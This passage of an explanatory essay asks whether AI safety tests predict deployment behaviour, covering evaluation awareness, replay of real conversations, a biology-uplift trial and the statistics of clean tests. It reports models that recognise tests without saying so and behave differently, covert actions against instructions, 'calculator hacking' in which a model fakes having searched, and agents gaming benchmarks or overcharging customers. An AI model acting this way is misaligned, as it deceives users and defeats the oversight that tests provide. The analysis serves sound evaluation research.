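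The bias can also go the other way. An organisation keen to test new programmes may already run several good ones, which leaves less for another to achieve. So an official can't correct for the bias by assuming that results elsewhere will always be somewhat worse.

Choosing sites at random would remove site-selection bias without requiring many sites. Effects across the 111 electricity sites had a standard deviation of 0.45 points, so the average of ten sites drawn at random would typically miss the overall average by about 0.14 points. Allcott's forecasts from the first ten volunteers missed the later sites' average by 0.41 to 0.66 points. Where random choice is impossible, he suggests trying especially hard to recruit reluctant sites, since they may resemble the places that never take part. Adjusting for the suppliers' characteristics gave unreliable forecasts until he had about 25 sites,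 far more than most programmes ever have.

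## Do safety tests of an AI system show how it will behave in deployment?

Before an AI company releases a new language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it tests whether the model will do something harmful, such as help with a crime or lie about its own work. The test environment corresponds to the study population, and deployment, when real customers use the model, is the target setting.

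In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of what it tends to do. A model that finds weaknesses in a computer network during a test can presumably find them elsewhere, but how often it lies may depend much more on who is asking and why. The leading developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind base release decisions partly on both kinds of test.

The Kenyan ministry could not copy the charity that had run the successful teaching programme, but an AI company can release exactly the model it tested. Even so, the company can't assume the model will behave as it did in the tests, because its behaviour also depends on the setting in which it is used.

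### What changes after release

An AI system receives different requests in deployment than in safety tests, because people who write the tests choose requests that are likely to provoke bad behaviour, and most customers ask for something else. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the test requests scored 0.19 against one another and only 0.055 against the real queries. The test requests may still resemble those of real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

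Tools matter because many models now work as agents, which take a series of actions, such as searching the web or editing files. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of what a pass or fail can hide. Some agents passed by finding the answers online. Others failed because a tool was missing or broken. Software maintainers would have rejected about half the solutions that passed one well-known programming test. In a simulated customer-service job, some agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

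Real users may also be more persistent than a test script, or less skilled than the expert who wrote it. A model's actions in a simulation harm no one, so it may behave worse there than with real customers.

All these differences have counterparts in schools and clinics. Another difference is harder to deal with, because the test itself can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Campbell and Stanley worried that an attitude test might alert viewers to a film's message. An AI model can detect that the whole situation is a test and change its behaviour in response.

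### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, a term that need not imply consciousness. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Evaluation Differential* that what matters for safety claims is that signs of a test can change a system's behaviour.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the models scored between 76 and 89. In each of the three main companies' model families, the newest model did best. These scores measure how well models can recognise tests when asked, which may differ from what they notice unprompted.

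Models don't always disclose that they have recognised a test. O'Brien reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72 per cent of the time and disclosed this in 11 per cent of interactions.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose workings are public. They could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones well above chance using each model's internal activity. But at most 6.1 per cent of any model's answers contained even a weak hint that it had recognised a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would contain such a hint. Researchers who examine only models' written answers will therefore miss most of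 the recognition.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one reason reliable testing before release has become harder. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because its output so often mentioned that it was being tested.

Recognising a test does harm only if it changes how a model behaves, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, trained a model to take fewer covert actions against its instructions. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that covert actions became more common when the experimenters suppressed the model's reasoning about being in a test, and less common when they introduced such reasoning. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes a similar result from Anthropic, whose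 researchers suppressed internal activity related to recognising a test.

Other findings point to a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found little change in models' behaviour when the models said they were in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which the effect differed between models in size and direction.

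The experiments that altered models' recognition of tests are better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of what models say, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. But they covered a few models in particular scenarios, and suppressing internal activity may disturb other things too. Their results also have to hold in new settings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies Pearl and Bareinboim's theory to this problem and warns that a change to a model's internals that makes it honest on one set of prompts may not make it honest in deployment.

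### Correcting for recognition

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases when it recognises a test and in 5 per cent of cases otherwise. It thinks it is in a test during 80 per cent of tests and 2 per cent of real use:

| | Cases the model takes for a test | Calculation | Misbehaviour overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 80% | 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 5 | 1.8% |
| Real use | 2% | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 5 | 4.9% |

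A company that reported the uncorrected test result would understate the problem by a factor of almost three. Recognition is a mediator between the setting and the behaviour, so the correction works like the one for cholesterol in the New York drug example. It uses the rates from the study and the weights from the target.

The correction assumes that the rates of 1 and 5 per cent are the same in deployment. They may not be, because the tests a model recognises may differ from the others in other ways too. Suppose recognition has no effect, but crude scenarios provoke misbehaviour 1 per cent of the time and subtle ones 5 per cent, and the model recognises only the crude ones. The test results would be the same as if recognition had caused the difference. If half the situations in deployment were crude and half subtle, the true rate would be 3 per cent, and the correction would have made the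 estimate too high.

Researchers must also know when the model has recognised a test. Suppose they rely on what it writes, and it mentions the test in only 3 of every 100 tests. Of the other 97, it recognised 77 without saying so and did not recognise 20, so the average rate across the 97 is about 1.8 per cent. The researchers would mistake this for the rate without recognition and predict 1.8 per cent in deployment, the same as if they had made no correction.

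Finally, there must be some tests that the model does not recognise. If it recognises every test, the overlap condition fails, because the data contain no examples of how the model behaves when it does not recognise that it is being tested.

An experiment can help with the first of these assumptions. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies whether models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of a test of the model's behaviour. If the models had already assumed this without saying so, the sentence should have changed nothing. The paper therefore takes the models' response to the sentence as evidence that unstated recognition of the test had not caused the original bias. However, adding a sentence cannot reliably make a model stop recognising a test.

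Running more of the same tests doesn't help. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of some behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in deployment-like contexts. In the example above, it is −3.1 percentage points. They prove that the differential cannot be calculated from an average score across both kinds of context. A model that always behaves well in test-like contexts and never in deployment-like ones has the same average as a model that behaves well half the time in both. To tell the two apart, evaluators have to run the same task in both kinds of context and compare the results.

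### Replaying real conversations

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists several remedies, including making tests more like deployment. In June 2026 OpenAI published a large trial of a method that builds tests from real deployment conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies became the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers graded the new model's real conversations in the same way and compared the rate with the forecast.

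The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the latest model, GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. They revised these forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes, and made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

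The researchers compared the method with two simpler ones. The first used OpenAI's existing tests, which cover only forbidden content and consist of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The second assumed that each rate would match the previous model's.

| Question | Replay | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Did a rate of forbidden content rise or fall? (three releases, changes of at least 1.5 times) | 12 of 13 right | Difficult prompts: 7 of 13 right |
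| The same question for changes of any size | 20 of 27 right | Difficult prompts: 16 of 27 right |
| Which forecast of GPT-5.4's rate was better? (forbidden content) | Better for 6 of 9 | Difficult prompts: better for 3 of 9 |
| Which forecast of GPT-5.4's rate was better? (all categories) | Better for 11 of 20 | Unchanged rates: better for 9 of 20 |

The result of 12 of 13 against 7 of 13 is the most impressive, but three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the difficult prompts on extremism, so they could not be used to predict a direction. Without extremism, the score is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10.

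Replay was no better overall than assuming that rates would not change (p = 0.66). It did better for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and worse for 6 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Williams and colleagues reasonably care most about large changes, but a company learns which rates have changed only after the release, so it can't use this pattern to decide beforehand which forecasts to trust. The comparison with the difficult prompts also became less favourable when the researchers corrected mistakes they had found after seeing the outcomes, and they say the comparison should not count as a confirmed result.

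Across all the releases, the typical forecast was still fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, so if the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the true rate might be 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

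### Where the forecasts went wrong

The researchers could investigate such errors by running the same model under different conditions, which an education ministry can seldom do with its programmes. After GPT-5.4's release, they had it replay its own conversations. The users' messages were the ones it had received in deployment, so any gap between the replayed rate and the real rate had to come from differences in the environment, such as tools that worked differently. They also compared GPT-5.4's behaviour in its own conversations with its behaviour in conversations from the previous model, GPT-5.2. The environment was the same both times, so this gap measured the effect of changed inputs.

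The largest errors came mostly from differences between the test environment and the real one. If the test environment had been a perfect copy, the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. As in Kenya, the method of delivery seems to have mattered more than differences between the people receiving the intervention. This is encouraging for OpenAI because it can improve its own software more easily than it can predict its customers' behavior.

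The study may understate how much changes in users' behaviour matter, because the models were successive versions of one product and people probably used them in much the same way. A model with new abilities may attract new requests, and *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that past conversations alone can't show what users will do next. The researchers also left out business customers, programmers who connect their own software to the model, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. A forecast for any of these would be a further extrapolation.

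Replay largely removed the signs of a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real ones and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100 per cent of traditional tests. However, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, whereas a new model tested before release has to continue conversations that another model began. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a conversation affected whether other models took it for a test, even after they replaced the last nine messages. The difference was mainly between models from different companies, so it may be small between two versions of ChatGPT, but it is a greater concern for a developer that borrows conversations from a competitor.

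Agents are harder to replay, because they act on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6 per cent of the time. Once the imitator could consult the original session, the code and a record of earlier responses, this rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give. The imitations therefore looked realistic to one model, which is weaker evidence than a correct forecast of behaviour in deployment.

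Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. The average error across three models was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time.

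Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the misbehaviour most closely linked to agents, such as lying about tools, as for other kinds. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it has little overlap with agents' work. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. A regulator could use public data to detect a model swearing at its users, but should not rely on it to judge how an agent behaves with access to a company's files.

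### Novices in a laboratory

Replay tests only the model's next reply, but many of the harms that worry governments depend on what a person does with that reply. Language models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, which raised the fear that they could help untrained people make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this fear in a randomised trial of people.

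Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76).

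The trial does not show that AI made no difference. With only nine successes, the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it to 2.6 times its level without AI. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of people without AI and 40.4 per cent of people with it to succeed. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

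The results showed signs of a modest benefit from AI. In growing cells, the task where most people succeeded, 68.8 per cent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. The researchers afterwards fitted a model that combined all the tasks, and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

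The written tests had scored the models without a user. Experts write the questions in technical language, and the model only has to answer them. A novice has to know what to ask, notice wrong answers and carry out the procedure by hand. The models often gave participants incorrect details for one of the tasks, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. In Cartwright's terms, expertise may be a support factor that was assumed in the written tests.

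The trial can't confirm this explanation, because it included no experts. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which counts against the idea that they just needed to use them more. They may still have needed to use them more skilfully. Researchers could test the explanation by randomly assigning AI access among both novices and trained biologists, or by giving some novices much more than the four hours of training in using AI that everyone received.

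The result is also hard to apply to later models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single trial as evidence about only one combination of people, task and AI system. Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable. They also supplied a laboratory and materials, which someone working alone would have to find, and they switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. An official who cited it as proof that today's models can't help novices could underestimate the risk, just as someone who relied on the written tests could overestimate it.

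### Which claims can a test support?

Kaur names three conditions for drawing a conclusion about deployment from a safety test. There must be enough test cases to detect harm at the rate that matters. The test inputs must represent the inputs in deployment. A pass must reflect a general tendency to avoid harm, not just to refuse certain wordings. Some models, for example, refuse a harmful request in the present tense but answer it when it is rephrased in the past tense.

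Only the first condition is a matter of arithmetic. If a model causes harm in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a harm rate of one in 1,000, a set of 520 prompts would come out clean 59 per cent of the time. A clean result on those prompts does support an upper limit. A harm rate above 0.57 per cent, or one in 174, would have produced at least one failure at least 95 per cent of the time. The number of clean tests needed for the same confidence grows quickly as the harm becomes rarer:

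| Harm rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Many prompts are variations on the same template, so they provide less information than the same number of independent prompts would. For example, 520 prompts in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

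Skilled attackers can learn more from far fewer attempts. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model misbehave, adapting their attempts to its replies. Suppose a team succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptably safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. But if the team would have succeeded against 85 per cent of acceptably safe models too, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make an attack a good test. Kaur recommends measuring that rate on a model known to be unsafe, which developers rarely report doing. Even then, the new model may recognise the attack as a test when the known unsafe model did not.

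However many tests come out clean, they limit the harm rate only for inputs like those tested. A model might fail only on a kind of request that is very rare in the test and common in deployment. Kaur concludes that without some assumption linking the two, a clean test puts no limit at all on harm in deployment. Vishwarupe and colleagues make a related point by sorting safety claims according to their form. Combining their scheme with Kaur's conditions gives roughly this:

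| Claim about deployment | What the test can provide | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this | One reproduced example | Users who can create similar conditions |
| It does this at most so often | An upper limit for the test inputs | Evidence that the test provokes the behaviour at least as much as real use does |
| It does this at a particular rate | The rate in the test | Representative inputs, a faithful environment and no effect of recognition, or a correction for each |
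| Its rate is below a safety limit | The distance between the test rate and the limit | Evidence that the rate in deployment is not higher by more than that distance |

A hidden gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in deployment does the most harm when the model is judged against a safety limit. Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine a model that schemes against its users in 5 per cent of tests, when the limit is 10 per cent. If recognising the tests lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in deployment is 25 per cent, far over the limit. A deliberately provocative test can support a claim of safety better than a realistic one, provided the model doesn't recognise it, because ordinary use should then produce less misbehaviour than the test did.

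Rare, severe harms are the hardest to measure with any method in this section. OpenAI says its replay method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a product handles 100 million conversations a day and fails catastrophically in one of every 10 million. It would fail ten times a day, but a replay of a million conversations would most likely find no failures. Ruling out such a rate by Kaur's standard would take about 30 million tests with no failures.

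Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for that selection, much as a researcher weights the participants in an unrepresentative trial. This could reveal rare failures that past conversations can trigger, but not failures that depend on a new tool or ability, because no past conversation involves it. Developers can search for such failures with red-teaming and watch for them after release. However, monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened, which is acceptable for calculator hacking but much less so for a harm that must not happen even once.
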